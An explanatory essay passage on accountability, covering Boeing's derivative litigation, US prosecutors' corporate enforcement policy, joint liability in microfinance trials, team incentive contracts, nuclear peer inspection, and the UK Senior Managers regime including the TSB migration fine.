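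Shareholders also sued Boeing's directors in Delaware on the company's behalf. In 2021, Judge Morgan Zurn let them pursue the claim that the board had made no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring safety, but dismissed the claims against individual executives (Fortune, 2021). The parties settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing, according to the Associated Press' *Judge OKs Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max*. Insurance therefore removed much of the personal cost that might have deterred other directors.

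The settlement changed how the board worked. Boeing set up a board committee on aerospace safety, agreed to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separated the jobs of chief executive and chair. By the time of the 2024 accident, the board was discussing safety at every meeting, and the committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes regular reports on supplier defects, debris left inside planes and poor record-keeping.

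These details come from a second lawsuit, which shareholders brought against 25 current and former directors and officers after the panel blew off. Zurn dismissed the suit on 13 August 2026. She explained that under Delaware law, shareholders have to show that directors saw a specific warning and ignored it in bad faith. Directors are not liable just because a general risk has led to an accident. The reports described many problems but had not put the board on notice of continuing violations of the law, and much of their content was unrelated to the accident.

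The first lawsuit gave Boeing's board a system for hearing about safety, which it had apparently lacked, but poor manufacturing still caused an accident. The new system also made it easier for the directors to show that they had been paying attention. A board that only wanted protection from lawsuits could set up the same committees and read the same reports, so having them is not evidence that the planes became safer, though Boeing might have had more accidents without them.

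### What prosecutors offer companies now

In March 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) introduced one policy for nearly all corporate crime except antitrust cases. Prosecutors will normally decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily reports its own offence, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. A company that falls short can still get a non-prosecution agreement with a shorter term and no monitor, according to the law firm BakerHostetler. The policy also offers penalty reductions of 50% to 75%, according to the National Law Review.

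This is close to what Arlen and Kraakman recommended, since it rewards a company for looking, but the reward may not always be big enough. When prosecutors decline a case, the company usually still has to give up its gains. If the drug company reported that it had hidden the side effect, it would lose the $100 million it had made and pay no fine. If it kept quiet, it would keep the money but risk the $500 million fine. Reporting is the better choice financially only if the company thinks its chance of being caught is above 20%.

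The department says that the policy will let it pursue guilty individuals quickly. That would address the weakness in the example, because a manager who knows that her company will probably report her has much more to fear than losing a few shares. But this will work only if prosecutors charge people, and similar intentions in 2015 did little to change their behaviour. Requiring companies to name an executive responsible for each area, as some countries do for banks, might make it easier to find the right person.

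Prosecutors were also lenient before the new policy. The law professor Kaleb Byars reviewed the 39 deferred agreements from 2021 to 2024 and found that about two-thirds set penalties below the minimum in the official sentencing guidelines, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kaleb Byars on the Case for Judicial Review of Deferred Prosecution Agreements*. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* counted 74 corporate settlements and publicly declined cases in 2025, about as many as in earlier years, but companies paid less in total.

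Monitors have the best evidence behind them of any part of these settlements, and the new policy lets many companies avoid having one. That may be reasonable for a company that found and reported its own offence, since it has shown that its internal checks work. It is harder to justify for a company like Boeing, which prosecutors had accused of failing to set up such checks.

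## When does joint liability make members check one another?

Joint liability gives each member of a group a reason to watch the others, because each must pay for the others' failures. Members already know how their group works, whereas an outsider sent by a prosecutor to watch a company has to learn how it works and can stay only a few years. In the Philippines, women who borrowed under joint liability knew more about each other's missed payments than women who borrowed without it, but they repaid no better. The rule seems most likely to help in small groups whose members can see each other's conduct and do something about it.

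### Why a bank makes neighbours pay for each other

A bank that lends $50 to a market trader who has no property to pledge can't easily find out whether she is honest or what she does with the money. Her neighbours may already know. Since the 1970s, Grameen Bank in Bangladesh and many other microfinance lenders, which make small loans to poor people, have therefore lent to groups whose members are liable for each other's debts. Giné and Karlan (2014) explain in *Group versus individual liability* that this should lead borrowers to turn away unreliable neighbours when they form a group, and later to watch how the others use the money and press them to repay.

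The legal scholar Daryl Levinson, quoted in *Collective sanctions widely realized*, argues that a group's members may face punishment simply because they are well placed to "identify, monitor, and control responsible individuals". On this theory it doesn't matter whether a group can be guilty, but punishing one makes sense only if its members can find out what the others are doing and stop them. It also makes more sense in a small group, because in a large one each member bears only a small share of the punishment.

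Suppose two traders, Asha and Bina, each owe a bank 100. Each business succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the other, and a trader whose business fails can't pay anything.

| | Both succeed (81%) | Only one succeeds (18%) | Both fail (1%) | Expected repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each owes only her own debt | 200 | 100 | 0 | 180 |
| A solvent partner pays both debts | 200 | 200 | 0 | 198 |
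| One failure leads both to stop paying | 200 | 0 | 0 | 162 |

The economists Besley and Coate explained in 1995 why both might stop paying. If the bank refuses new loans to both traders unless it gets the whole 200, and Asha can afford only 100, she gains nothing by paying her own debt. Joint liability therefore brings in more money only if a solvent partner covers the other's debt more than half the time. This threshold holds for any chance of success, provided both traders have the same chance.

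So far neither trader has checked on the other, and the extra 18 comes only from insurance. If watching each other raised each trader's chance of success to 0.95, the bank could expect 199.5 if a solvent partner paid both debts, and 180.5 even if one failure led both to stop paying. Enough monitoring can therefore make up for the loss from partners who stop paying when the other fails.

Asha will watch Bina only if it is worth the trouble. If she expects to cover Bina's debt when Bina fails, raising Bina's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.95 saves Asha 4.5 on average. In a group of five, the others would share the cost, so the same effort would save her less than a third as much. She might also leave the checking to someone else, as the nurses in the volunteer's dilemma leave the phone call to one another.

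Borrowers sometimes stop paying together. Giné and Karlan describe a study of a Muslim organisation's fatwa that forced Muslims to default on their microfinance loans. People who had borrowed through several groups tended to default on loans from the groups with relatively more Muslims, where they would have had to cover more of other members' debt. In 80% of the groups, either everyone repaid or nobody did, but the same was true of only 20% of neighbourhoods. This suggests that liability within the group, rather than pressure from neighbours, caused at least some of the defaults.

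### Can a group penalty make people work harder?

A group penalty can also make each member work harder, even if members can't see what the others do. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982).

Four people restore furniture together. Each would need at least 60 to make working hard worthwhile, and each who does so adds 100 to the team's income, so the team is better off if all four work hard. But if they split the income equally, a member who works hard gets only 25 of the 100 she adds, so she would rather take it easy. To give everyone the right incentive, the team would have to pay each member the full 100 she adds, which means paying out 400 for every 100 of extra income. No rule that divides exactly what the team earns can do this.

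Holmström's solution is to let someone outside the team run a pay scheme that doesn't always pay out everything the team earns. For example, an owner could pay each member 100 if the team earns 400, and nothing if it earns less. A member who expects the other three to work hard gains 40 by doing the same, and gets no pay if she doesn't. Border's lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) set out the model. Members can't observe each other's effort in it, so the incentive doesn't depend on anyone watching.

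The scheme has two weaknesses. A member who expects even one colleague to slack has no reason to work, so members who expect slacking will slack too. The owner also profits from failure, because if one member slacks the team earns 300 and the owner keeps it all. Letting the members divide the 300 among themselves would remove the penalty. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) describes a way round this, a "massacre" contract that punishes every member but one when results are poor. The money stays in the team, and when members dislike risk, the contract works in more situations than any other that pays out the full income. But the member who escapes punishment could be the one who caused the failure.

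Group incentives also seem to work better in small teams. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) show in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* that small teams can have more efficient contracts than large ones when an employer sees only the team's joint output. *Incentives, Team Production, Transaction Costs and the Optimal Contract*, a study of a copper mine's payroll, finds that the mine's team bonus produced less profit than an ideal scheme would have if the company could see everyone's effort. It attributes two-thirds of the shortfall to incentive problems and free-riding within the teams.

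### What happened when lenders changed the rule

The best test of joint liability would change only that rule, and Giné and Karlan came close to this with the Green Bank of Caraga on the Philippine island of Leyte. The bank lent to women with small businesses, who belonged to centres of 15 to 30 or more and, within those, to groups of five. If a woman didn't pay, the other four in her group had to, and then the rest of the centre. Between August 2004 and May 2005, the bank removed this rule at 80 randomly chosen centres and kept it at 89. Women in both kinds of centre still met every week and paid in front of each other.

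Almost three years after the experiment began, default was no higher at the centres without joint liability. The share of the balance overdue at the end of a loan had changed by somewhere between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. But there was little room for improvement, because on average only about 0.2% of the balance was overdue.

The women without joint liability did monitor each other less. After about a year, they were worse at saying how many payments other members had missed, and the newer members among them were worse at predicting who would miss one next. They may have known less partly because nobody had asked them to cover the missed payments. But existing members knew newcomers better at the centres without joint liability. Giné and Karlan think this is because women were more willing to invite friends and relatives when they wouldn't have to punish them for not paying.

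Paying in public may have been enough to keep women repaying, since a woman who wanted to borrow informally from her neighbours had a reputation to keep. Women with weaker ties to the other members were more likely to have trouble repaying after the bank removed joint liability. The bank also hadn't enforced the rule strictly. It had already given new loans to reliable women when others in their group were in default, so the threat of losing credit was weaker than it looked.

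Joint liability also had drawbacks for the bank. Centres without it had about three more active clients, against an average of 15, and were 14 percentage points less likely to close. Reliable borrowers have a reason to avoid a group in which they may have to repay other members' loans. However, loans were smaller without joint liability, and J-PAL's *Group Versus Individual Liability in the Philippines*, a summary by a network of researchers who run randomised trials, reports no change in the bank's overall profitability.

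These women had originally joined under joint liability, so the bank might still have been benefiting from careful selection. Giné and Karlan therefore ran another trial in 124 communities that were new to the bank, randomly assigning each to joint liability, no joint liability, or joint liability on the first loan only. The bank opened centres in only 68 of them, partly because some loan officers didn't want to lend without guarantors. Again, default rates did not differ significantly.

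In India, borrowers from one lender missed fewer payments after it introduced joint liability. Saath, a charity in Ahmedabad, stopped making individual loans in November 2007 and offered only group loans from then on. *Liability Structure in Small-Scale Finance* (Carpena, Cole and colleagues, 2012) covers 276 borrowers who had both kinds of loan, 748 loans in total. Existing loans ran their course, so people switched at different times, and the researchers could compare those who had switched with those who hadn't yet. Borrowers missed almost 20% of monthly payments on individual loans but only 0.1% on group loans. After allowing for differences between borrowers and between months, the researchers estimated that joint liability made a missed payment 11.2 percentage points less likely.

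The lender changed other things at the same time. The interest rate rose from 18% to 24%, the average loan grew from about 10,000 to 18,000 rupees, and staff began collecting from a group leader rather than from each borrower. The higher interest rate should have made repayment harder, so it can't explain the improvement. Individual borrowers had needed two guarantors, but Saath had never seized the savings of any borrower or guarantor. The study therefore compares joint liability that staff enforced with individual liability that they mostly didn't. When a group member missed a payment, staff collected it from the others, so some payments that borrowers seemed to make may have come from their partners. Almost 80% of the people who finished an individual loan and were eligible for a group loan didn't take one, and it isn't clear how they would have behaved if they had.

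In *Group Lending or Individual Lending*, Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues (2011) compared group and individual loans among 1,148 women in 40 Mongolian villages. They randomly chose 15 villages for group loans, 15 for individual loans and 10 for no loans from the programme. Neither kind of loan involved public repayment meetings, and there was no difference in default. The threat of paying for others may still have had an effect, because the bank held collateral for 91% of the individual loans, which gave those borrowers a separate reason to repay.

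The women in the group-loan villages used the money differently, though. They were about 10 percentage points more likely to own a business than women in villages without loans, and their households consumed about 17% more food. Individual loans had weaker effects. Over time, group borrowers gave less money to friends, while individual borrowers gave more. Attanasio and colleagues suggest groups may have kept their members from spending the loans on other things. But women in the group-loan villages also borrowed more often and for longer, so group discipline may not explain the whole difference.

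| | What changed | Sample | Effect on repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, existing centres | Bank removed joint liability at random | 169 centres | None |
| Philippines, new areas | Bank offered loans with or without joint liability at random | 124 communities, of which 68 got a centre | None |
| India | Lender introduced joint liability and changed other terms | 276 borrowers | 11 percentage points fewer missed payments |
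| Mongolia | Bank offered group or individual loans at random | 1,148 women in 40 villages | No difference between the two |

Laboratory games suggest that seeing what a partner does isn't enough to limit risk-taking, and that being able to refuse a partner's project works better. Attanasio and colleagues describe an experiment in Peru in which joint liability led people to take more risks when they knew each other's investments. When they could choose their partners, they took far fewer risks. In Greg Fischer's games, borrowers also took more risks because they expected a partner to bail them out, but the problem shrank when partners had to approve each other's projects in advance.

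### Bankers with more to lose

The manager in the drug company example could gamble with the company's money because she owned only 0.1% of its shares. In nineteenth-century New England, some bank managers had much more at stake than others, partly because of when they had married. Traditionally, a husband's creditors could take property his wife brought to the marriage. New laws protected her property, but only for couples who married after the laws passed, so bankers who married later had less to lose if their bank failed.

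*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares the two groups from 1867 to 1880. Banks whose managers had married after the law changed borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873. Bankers who married later may have differed in other ways, such as being younger. But the effects were strongest among those whose liability had fallen the most, as one would expect if liability was the cause.

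Bankers with more to lose might also have refused to finance good but risky projects. Koudijs and colleagues tested this by checking whether about 1,000 manufacturing firms had invested in steam power, which was expensive to install. Firms were more likely to use it in counties with more banking capital, but it made no difference whether the bankers had married before or after a law.

These bankers stood to lose their own families' money through decisions they controlled. From the 1860s to the 1930s, shareholders in United States national banks had extra liability too. If the bank failed, they could lose what they had paid for their shares and then have to pay up to the shares' face value as well. A family that owned half of a small-town bank could question the manager and replace him. Someone with ten shares in a large bank had the same liability per share but almost no influence, and might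 have found it easier to sell at the first sign of trouble than to try to prevent it.

### Why nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants using teams that include staff from other operators. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's study based on more than a hundred interviews, describes the institute as a surprising success for self-regulation. Rees found that safety practices had been appalling before the accident and that the institute became a powerful force for change.

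Operators also share the cost of a large accident. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if the damage exceeds the responsible operator's insurance, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. But Congress introduced this rule in 1975, and the operators didn't set up the institute until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so sharing the cost was not enough by itself to make them inspect one another. The accident showed them that they also shared a reputation, and it probably worried them more than the chance of having to contribute.

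We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the institute, because the government was acting too. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how the accident led to more regulation and stricter enforcement. This probably helped the institute too, since an operator who ignored its inspectors risked trouble with a regulator that could close the plant.

The operators could also check one another more easily because there were only a few dozen of them and their engineers could understand each other's plants. Most were regional monopolies at the time, so they had little to lose by letting another operator look round. Companies that compete directly, as AI developers do, would have more reason to keep rivals' inspectors out.

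### Punishing people who did nothing wrong

If Asha and Bina each cover the other's debt whenever they can, one will pay for the other's failure in 18 of every 100 such pairs. The one who pays may have done nothing wrong, and even careful checking might not have prevented the failure. The law professor George Fletcher accepts that a tribe might have a duty to help a government find an offender, but he objects that "it doesn't follow from collective guilt that you can impose collective punishment".

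The objection is weaker for borrowers than for a tribe. Asha agreed to the rule and got a loan in return, and she may have chosen Bina as her partner. People don't usually choose their tribe or the other residents of their village. But Asha's consent means less if no other lender will serve her.

Group punishment can also deter people without making them monitor each other. A man may refrain from a crime because he fears what will happen to his family, even if they could not have stopped him. In *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens* (2017), the legal historian Adriaan Lanni argues that the Athenians used group punishments mainly to deter, but she thinks only the punishment of whole boards of magistrates worked by making members monitor each other. That fits Levinson's theory, because magistrates on a board worked together and could question a colleague's accounts. Punishing people who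 had no chance to monitor the offender is harder to justify.

Those who impose collective punishment may have motives other than deterrence. Dillbary and Miceli (2023) found that enforcers often act out of self-interest and bigotry. An official who dislikes a minority, for example, can punish all of its members for one person's crime and claim that the aim is deterrence.

Joint liability can also encourage people to hide wrongdoing. Suppose ten technicians will each lose a $1,000 bonus if an inspector discovers that one of them has skipped a safety test. Until someone skips a test, they all have a reason to make sure that everyone does them. Afterward, they all have a reason to keep quiet, because speaking up would cost them and their nine colleagues their bonuses. Letting whoever reports the problem keep the bonus would help, just as prosecutors offer lower fines to encourage companies to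 report their own crimes. The other nine might still retaliate against that person.

A lender can sometimes use what members know about each other without making them pay for each other. Giné and Karlan describe a proposal by the economists Rai and Sjöström, in which the bank asks borrowers to report on one another when somebody doesn't pay. It then punishes those who could have paid but chose not to, and spares those whose businesses failed. This is more work for the bank, which has to compare the reports and decide whom to believe. Giné and Karlan say it is unclear whether loan officers ask borrowers such questions in practice, even when the whole group is present.

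## Does naming responsible individuals work better?

With joint liability, a lender doesn't need to find out which member of a group was at fault. Britain's banking rules instead require each bank to record in advance which senior manager is responsible for what. Managers in Britain and Australia report that such rules have made people more careful and clarified who makes decisions. But most of the evidence comes from people affected by the rules, and British regulators have penalised very few senior managers.

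### How the British regime works

British taxpayers rescued several banks in 2008, but regulators struggled to hold the banks' leaders to account. After the collapse of HBOS, one of the largest, they fined only one former executive, Peter Cummings, who had run its lending to companies. In 2013 a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making". It warned that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020).

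Parliament created that regime in response. It has applied to banks since March 2016 and now also covers insurers and most other financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, enforces it where the safety of banks and insurers is at stake. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforces it where the concern is how firms treat their customers and the markets.

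The regulators list duties, known as prescribed responsibilities, and a bank must assign each one to one or more senior managers. They include the bank's culture, its whistleblowing arrangements and its use of outside suppliers. Every senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of its management structure. When something goes wrong, the regulator can look up who was in charge of it instead of working this out from old emails.

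Senior managers must take reasonable steps to keep their area of the business under control and make sure it follows the rules, and they must delegate with care. They aren't automatically at fault when something in their area fails. The PRA may consider the firm's size and complexity when judging whether they met these duties. Walters and Zamil, quoted in Starling (2023), call reasonable steps a "hook" for accountability because the duty ties senior managers to what their subordinates do. They add that judging one person's conduct may not be straightforward.

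A much larger group of staff below the senior managers could seriously harm the firm or its customers through their mistakes. The firm itself must certify each year that these people are fit for their jobs. Anyone hiring for these or senior manager posts must get references covering the previous six years.

The regulators have normally had to approve senior managers before they start. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146. By then it had never formally rejected anyone, but firms withdrew 98 applications that year, some perhaps because they expected a refusal.

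### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

TSB, a British bank with 5.2 million customers, used to run on the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds. Sabadell, a Spanish bank, bought TSB and planned to move it to a new platform, which its own IT company, SABIS, would build and run. TSB made the move over a weekend in April 2018. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. TSB didn't fully resolve the problems until December.

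Carlos Abarca was TSB's chief information officer. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) lists his duties, which included designing and managing the migration and overseeing TSB's relationship with SABIS. He knew the supplier well, having run its Spanish arm before he joined TSB. In October 2017 he and other executives reported problems with the few services that had already moved to the new platform, some of them caused by defects that testing had missed. Even so, he didn't make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could handle the rest of the migration.

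SABIS depended on 85 other suppliers, four of which it considered critical. On 5 April 2018 it wrote to Abarca that it was confident the platform would be ready, although some tests were unfinished. Three of the four critical suppliers had told SABIS they were ready, and the fourth did so five days later, but most of these confirmations mentioned work still to do. Abarca didn't check whether SABIS had scrutinised them, and didn't ask for an updated letter. On 17 April he gave the board a written assurance that covered SABIS in one paragraph, ending "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon". The board's papers did not include SABIS's letter.

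The PRA concluded that he had failed to take reasonable steps. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, and it acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the migration from its original date in November 2017. It set his fine at 15% of his income of £777,357 in the previous tax year, then reduced the fine by 30% because he agreed to settle.

| | TSB | Carlos Abarca |
|---|---|---|
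| What the PRA found | The bank did not manage SABIS with due skill, care and diligence | He did not take reasonable steps to make sure that the bank managed SABIS properly |
| Fine before the discount | £27,000,000 | £116,600 |
| Fine after the discount | £18,900,000 | £81,620 |

The FCA also fined TSB, bringing the bank's total to £48.65 million, almost 600 times what Abarca paid, according to a news release from the Prudential Regulation Authority. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings* reports that TSB also paid its customers £32.7 million in redress. Sabadell, which also owned the overly optimistic supplier, bore the cost of the bank's fine, whereas Abarca was fined personally and could have questioned the supplier further.

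The fine alone was probably too small to change what a manager does. Suppose someone in Abarca's position thought there was a 10% chance that the migration would fail, and a 25% chance that the regulator would fine him if it did. His expected fine would be about £2,040, less than he earned in a working day. A manager under pressure to launch on time might accept that risk. The public finding of fault is likely to matter more, because it can prevent a manager from getting future jobs.

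Abarca is harder to call a scapegoat than Mark Forkner, the Boeing pilot whom a jury acquitted. He was one of the bank's most senior executives, and his duties were on record before anything went wrong. But he was the only person the regulators fined over the migration, even though he shared responsibility for the outsourcing rules with another senior manager and the board had accepted one paragraph in place of evidence.

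### How many managers have regulators penalised?

Regulators penalised only one person under the regime in its first six years, according to *Rumblings over UK review of ‘bad apples’ regime*. He was Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, whom they fined in 2018 over his handling of a whistleblower's complaint.

The FCA closed 32 investigations into senior managers between January 2022 and October 2024, according to its response to a freedom of information request, *Reference Case Number*. Two ended in a fine or public censure, 28 ended in no formal action, and in the other two the FCA dropped the suspected breaches of the regime during the investigation. It opened 12 such investigations in 2022 and 11 in 2023, but only one in the first ten months of 2024.

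The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, admitted to a House of Lords committee that staff had investigated nearly every case that reached them, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2024). The FCA's chief executive wanted no more than a third of investigations to end without action, but 93% of those into senior managers had ended that way. New cases have increased since. Between November 2024 and July 2025 the FCA opened investigations into seven senior managers, three of them chief executives, according to the law firm Ashurst.

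A small number of penalties could mean that the regime prevents misconduct, that it is hard to prove a manager's steps were unreasonable, or that nobody enforces the rules, so the number alone doesn't show whether the regime works. An investigation that ends in no action may still deter other managers somewhat, because it is unpleasant for the manager investigated.

### What the evaluations found

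For its 2020 review, the Prudential Regulation Authority surveyed 140 banks and insurers, of which about 120 responded. 94% of the senior managers and 96% of the firms said the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample was less than a tenth of the 1,500 firms concerned, though 120 well-chosen firms can represent 1,500 reasonably well. A bigger problem, which the regulator acknowledged, is that firms were answering a survey from their own regulator. The survey also collected opinions about behaviour rather than measuring it.

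The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank employees whether senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. These employees had less reason to please the regulator. The survey's coverage widened over the period, so some of the rise may reflect a change in who answered. Trust in bank leaders might also have recovered anyway as the crisis receded.

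The review found no sign that the regime had made bonus cuts larger or more frequent. Banks and insurers reported nearly 400 incidents between 2014 and 2018 that led them to cut someone's bonus, but the rules that allow this are older than the regime.

Australia introduced a similar regime for banks in 2018, after scandals over bad financial advice and fees for services customers never received. Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations. They found that executives felt more accountable and were more diligent about risk as a result, which they had expected from experiments on accountability. In her slides on the research, Sheedy explains that people who expect to be evaluated look for more information, prepare for objections and rely less on quick intuition.

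The interviewees also reported less groupthink in committees, because members knew that individuals would have to answer for a decision. *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021) describes senior managers consulting risk and compliance staff more often. But the interviewees were executives in risk, compliance and internal assurance, so the regime had given many of them more influence. Only 18 of the 41 were personally accountable under it.

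The effects of the Australian regime are also hard to separate from those of other events at the time. A royal commission was exposing misconduct in the industry, and in 2019 the chief executive and chairman of the bank Westpac lost their jobs over a money-laundering scandal. Other banks then reviewed their own controls and spent more on them. Canestrari-Soh thinks the regime strengthened this reaction, because executives knew what they would personally have to answer for. The regulator had brought no case under the regime by early 2021, so any fear the regime caused came from boards and press coverage rather than from fines. Banks that took up the regime enthusiastically improved the most, but they may have been better run to begin with.

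Hickman and Brener (2024) interviewed senior people in UK financial services eight years after the regime began. In *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, they report that some described more careful decisions and better records of them. Their full article, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, reports general agreement that documentation and accountability had improved, but conflicting views on culture and professionalism. None of this research compares banks under such a regime with similar banks outside it.

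### The American rule on signing the accounts

The United States has had a narrower rule since 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in response to fraud at Enron and other companies. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify its accounts. Certifying accounts that they know to be false is a crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years if they do so wilfully.

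Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the rule. The healthcare company had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and several testified against him. Scrushy said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Four years later, in a civil case with a lower standard of proof, a judge ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

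A signatory who certifies the accounts can't claim they were someone else's job, but can still claim not to have known they were false. The British duty to take reasonable steps goes further, since Abarca was at fault for not finding out. The effect of certification on fraud is hard to measure because the same Act also tightened the rules on auditors and internal controls, and nearly all listed companies had to comply at about the same time.

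### Do managers protect themselves instead of the bank?

The best-supported objection to naming individuals is that it creates paperwork. Some of Hickman and Brener's interviewees said that managers "lawyer up" and avoid risks for fear of personal liability. In Australia, the most common complaint was the work of documenting reasonable steps. Some documents are needed to find out later who decided what, but managers can also produce them instead of doing the work. Abarca's assurance to the board, for example, recorded that he was satisfied, and the directors relied on it, but it contained no new evidence that the supplier was ready.

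Another worry is that managers will blame their juniors. In the four and a half years to October 2020, firms reported to the PRA that they had disciplined people in senior manager posts 16 times and certified staff 104 times. The gap could reflect senior managers passing blame down, but certified staff are far more numerous, so firms with honest disciplinary procedures could report the same numbers. The regime's main safeguard is that senior managers who delegate tasks remain answerable for how they delegate them. That helps against a manager who blames a junior, but not if the firm dismisses the junior quietly and the regulator never hears of it.

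Personal liability also gives managers a reason to hide bad news, which the regime tries to counter by making concealment an offence. In 2024 the FCA fined Kristo Käärmann, chief executive of the payments company Wise, £350,000 after he went more than seven months without telling it that the tax authority had penalised him over an undeclared tax bill, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *FCA* (2024). Jes Staley paid a further fine in 2025 for not being open with the FCA about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson. Both men hid or failed to mention facts about themselves. The rule may work less well for a technical fault that only a few engineers know about.

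The PRA considered 120 disciplinary reports in four and a half years a modest number. Firms may be reluctant to report because a finding can appear in someone's references for later jobs, and the PRA wondered whether employers were using references too punitively. Employers also fear that former staff will sue over a bad reference, so some write vague ones. Aviation and hospitals try to encourage reporting by protecting people who report honest mistakes.

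### Who takes the job, and who pays the fine?

There is little sign that personal liability has deterred good candidates, despite banks' warnings that it would. Most firms told the PRA that the regime hadn't stopped them recruiting the people they needed, although some had trouble attracting technology specialists, who were in demand everywhere. Hickman and Brener heard that a few candidates for non-executive directorships had been put off, but their interviewees generally saw little effect and didn't support reports that candidates were asking for "danger money". Canestrari-Soh found little evidence of recruitment problems in Australia either.

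Several firms later said that the rules deterred candidates from abroad, particularly Americans, according to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). They were responding to a consultation on easing the rules, so they had an incentive to stress the drawbacks. They also blamed slow approvals and the British practice of deferring bonuses. But interviews with people who hold these jobs can easily miss those who turned them down.

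A fine deters a manager only if the manager pays it. In the Boeing shareholders' case, insurers paid on the directors' behalf. Under British rules, a firm can't insure its staff against FCA fines or pay the fines for them, although insurance can cover their legal costs. An employer could still get round the ban by paying a higher salary in advance, so the lack of evidence for such extra pay is reassuring.

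### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the government and both regulators proposed simplifying the regime, and they now aim to halve the burden on firms. The government received 58 responses, mostly from firms and trade associations. Firms with many certified staff said the annual checks required thousands of assessments, and several called the certificate a formality. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) sets out a first round of changes, most of which took effect in April 2026. They include simpler rules on references, criminal record checks and temporary cover for absent managers.

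The larger changes need legislation, which the government introduced in the House of Lords in May 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, goes through the bill. It would do the following:

- Remove the certification of less senior staff from the law and leave the regulators to decide what should replace it.
- Let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators, without waiting for approval.
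- Repeal the legal requirement for statements of responsibilities, though the regulators could still require them in their own rules.
- End the legal duties to train staff on the conduct rules and to report disciplinary action under them.

Senior managers would still have to take reasonable steps. Ending the annual certificates looks sensible if they have become a formality. The statements of responsibilities are more valuable, because without one Abarca could have argued that the supplier was somebody else's responsibility. If the regulators stopped requiring them, or let them go out of date, it would be harder to identify the person responsible after a failure. Some respondents also warned that having too few senior managers would leave gaps or overload those who remained.

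It can also be hard to say what counts as reasonable steps when an AI system makes the decisions. The Mills Review, published in July 2026, examined AI in retail finance for the FCA. According to Simmons & Simmons, no respondents wanted a different model of accountability. But the review identified a problem where AI acts within set limits and people only monitor it, because a manager would struggle to prove that anyone had meaningful control. It called for clearer guidance. Some people want executives at AI developers to have similar personal duties.

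### Beside the company's liability or instead of it?

Making named individuals responsible can't replace company liability, partly because individuals don't have enough money to compensate customers. Abarca's fine would have covered about a quarter of 1% of what TSB paid its customers. The company also sets the budget and the timetable. If regulators fined only individuals, a bank could set an impossible deadline, pay someone well to take responsibility for it, and replace them after the failure.

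A company's liability can't replace named duties either, as the example of the drug company's manager showed. Morris, a regulatory specialist quoted by Global Relay, thinks a board "nods off" at the mention of fines on companies but pays attention when directors could be fined themselves. That is one person's opinion, but it fits what happened at Australian banks after Westpac's leaders lost their jobs. Named duties might also help American prosecutors, who settle with most companies without charging any individuals.

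Most firms in the PRA's survey thought that individual duties complemented the board's collective responsibility, though a few reported some tension. Directors had feared that boards would split into members with named duties and members without, but the PRA saw no such trend.

At TSB, though, naming one person may have made others less careful. Abarca was officially responsible for the migration's risks, and the directors accepted his assurance that the supplier was ready without seeing the letter he relied on. Fining the bank as well as the individual gives directors a reason to ask for such evidence themselves.

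## When does blaming nobody make an organisation safer?

Anyone who expects punishment for a mistake has a reason to hide bad news, including managers who could face a personal fine. Aviation regulators, hospitals and software companies therefore often promise not to punish honest errors. This seems to bring in more reports, but the reports improve safety only if somebody then has to fix what went wrong. The promise works badly for rules that people knowingly ignore, and senior managers can use it to avoid responsibility.

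### Why punishing errors can hide their causes

Suppose a hospital pharmacy keeps two drugs in nearly identical vials on the same shelf. Nurses pick up the wrong one 50 times a year and almost always notice in time. If they report 30 of these slips, the pharmacist can see that nurses keep confusing the same two drugs, and move one of them. If the hospital disciplines nurses for such slips, they may become careful enough to make only 25 a year. But if they then report only one, the pharmacist will probably put it down to a careless nurse and leave the vials where they are.

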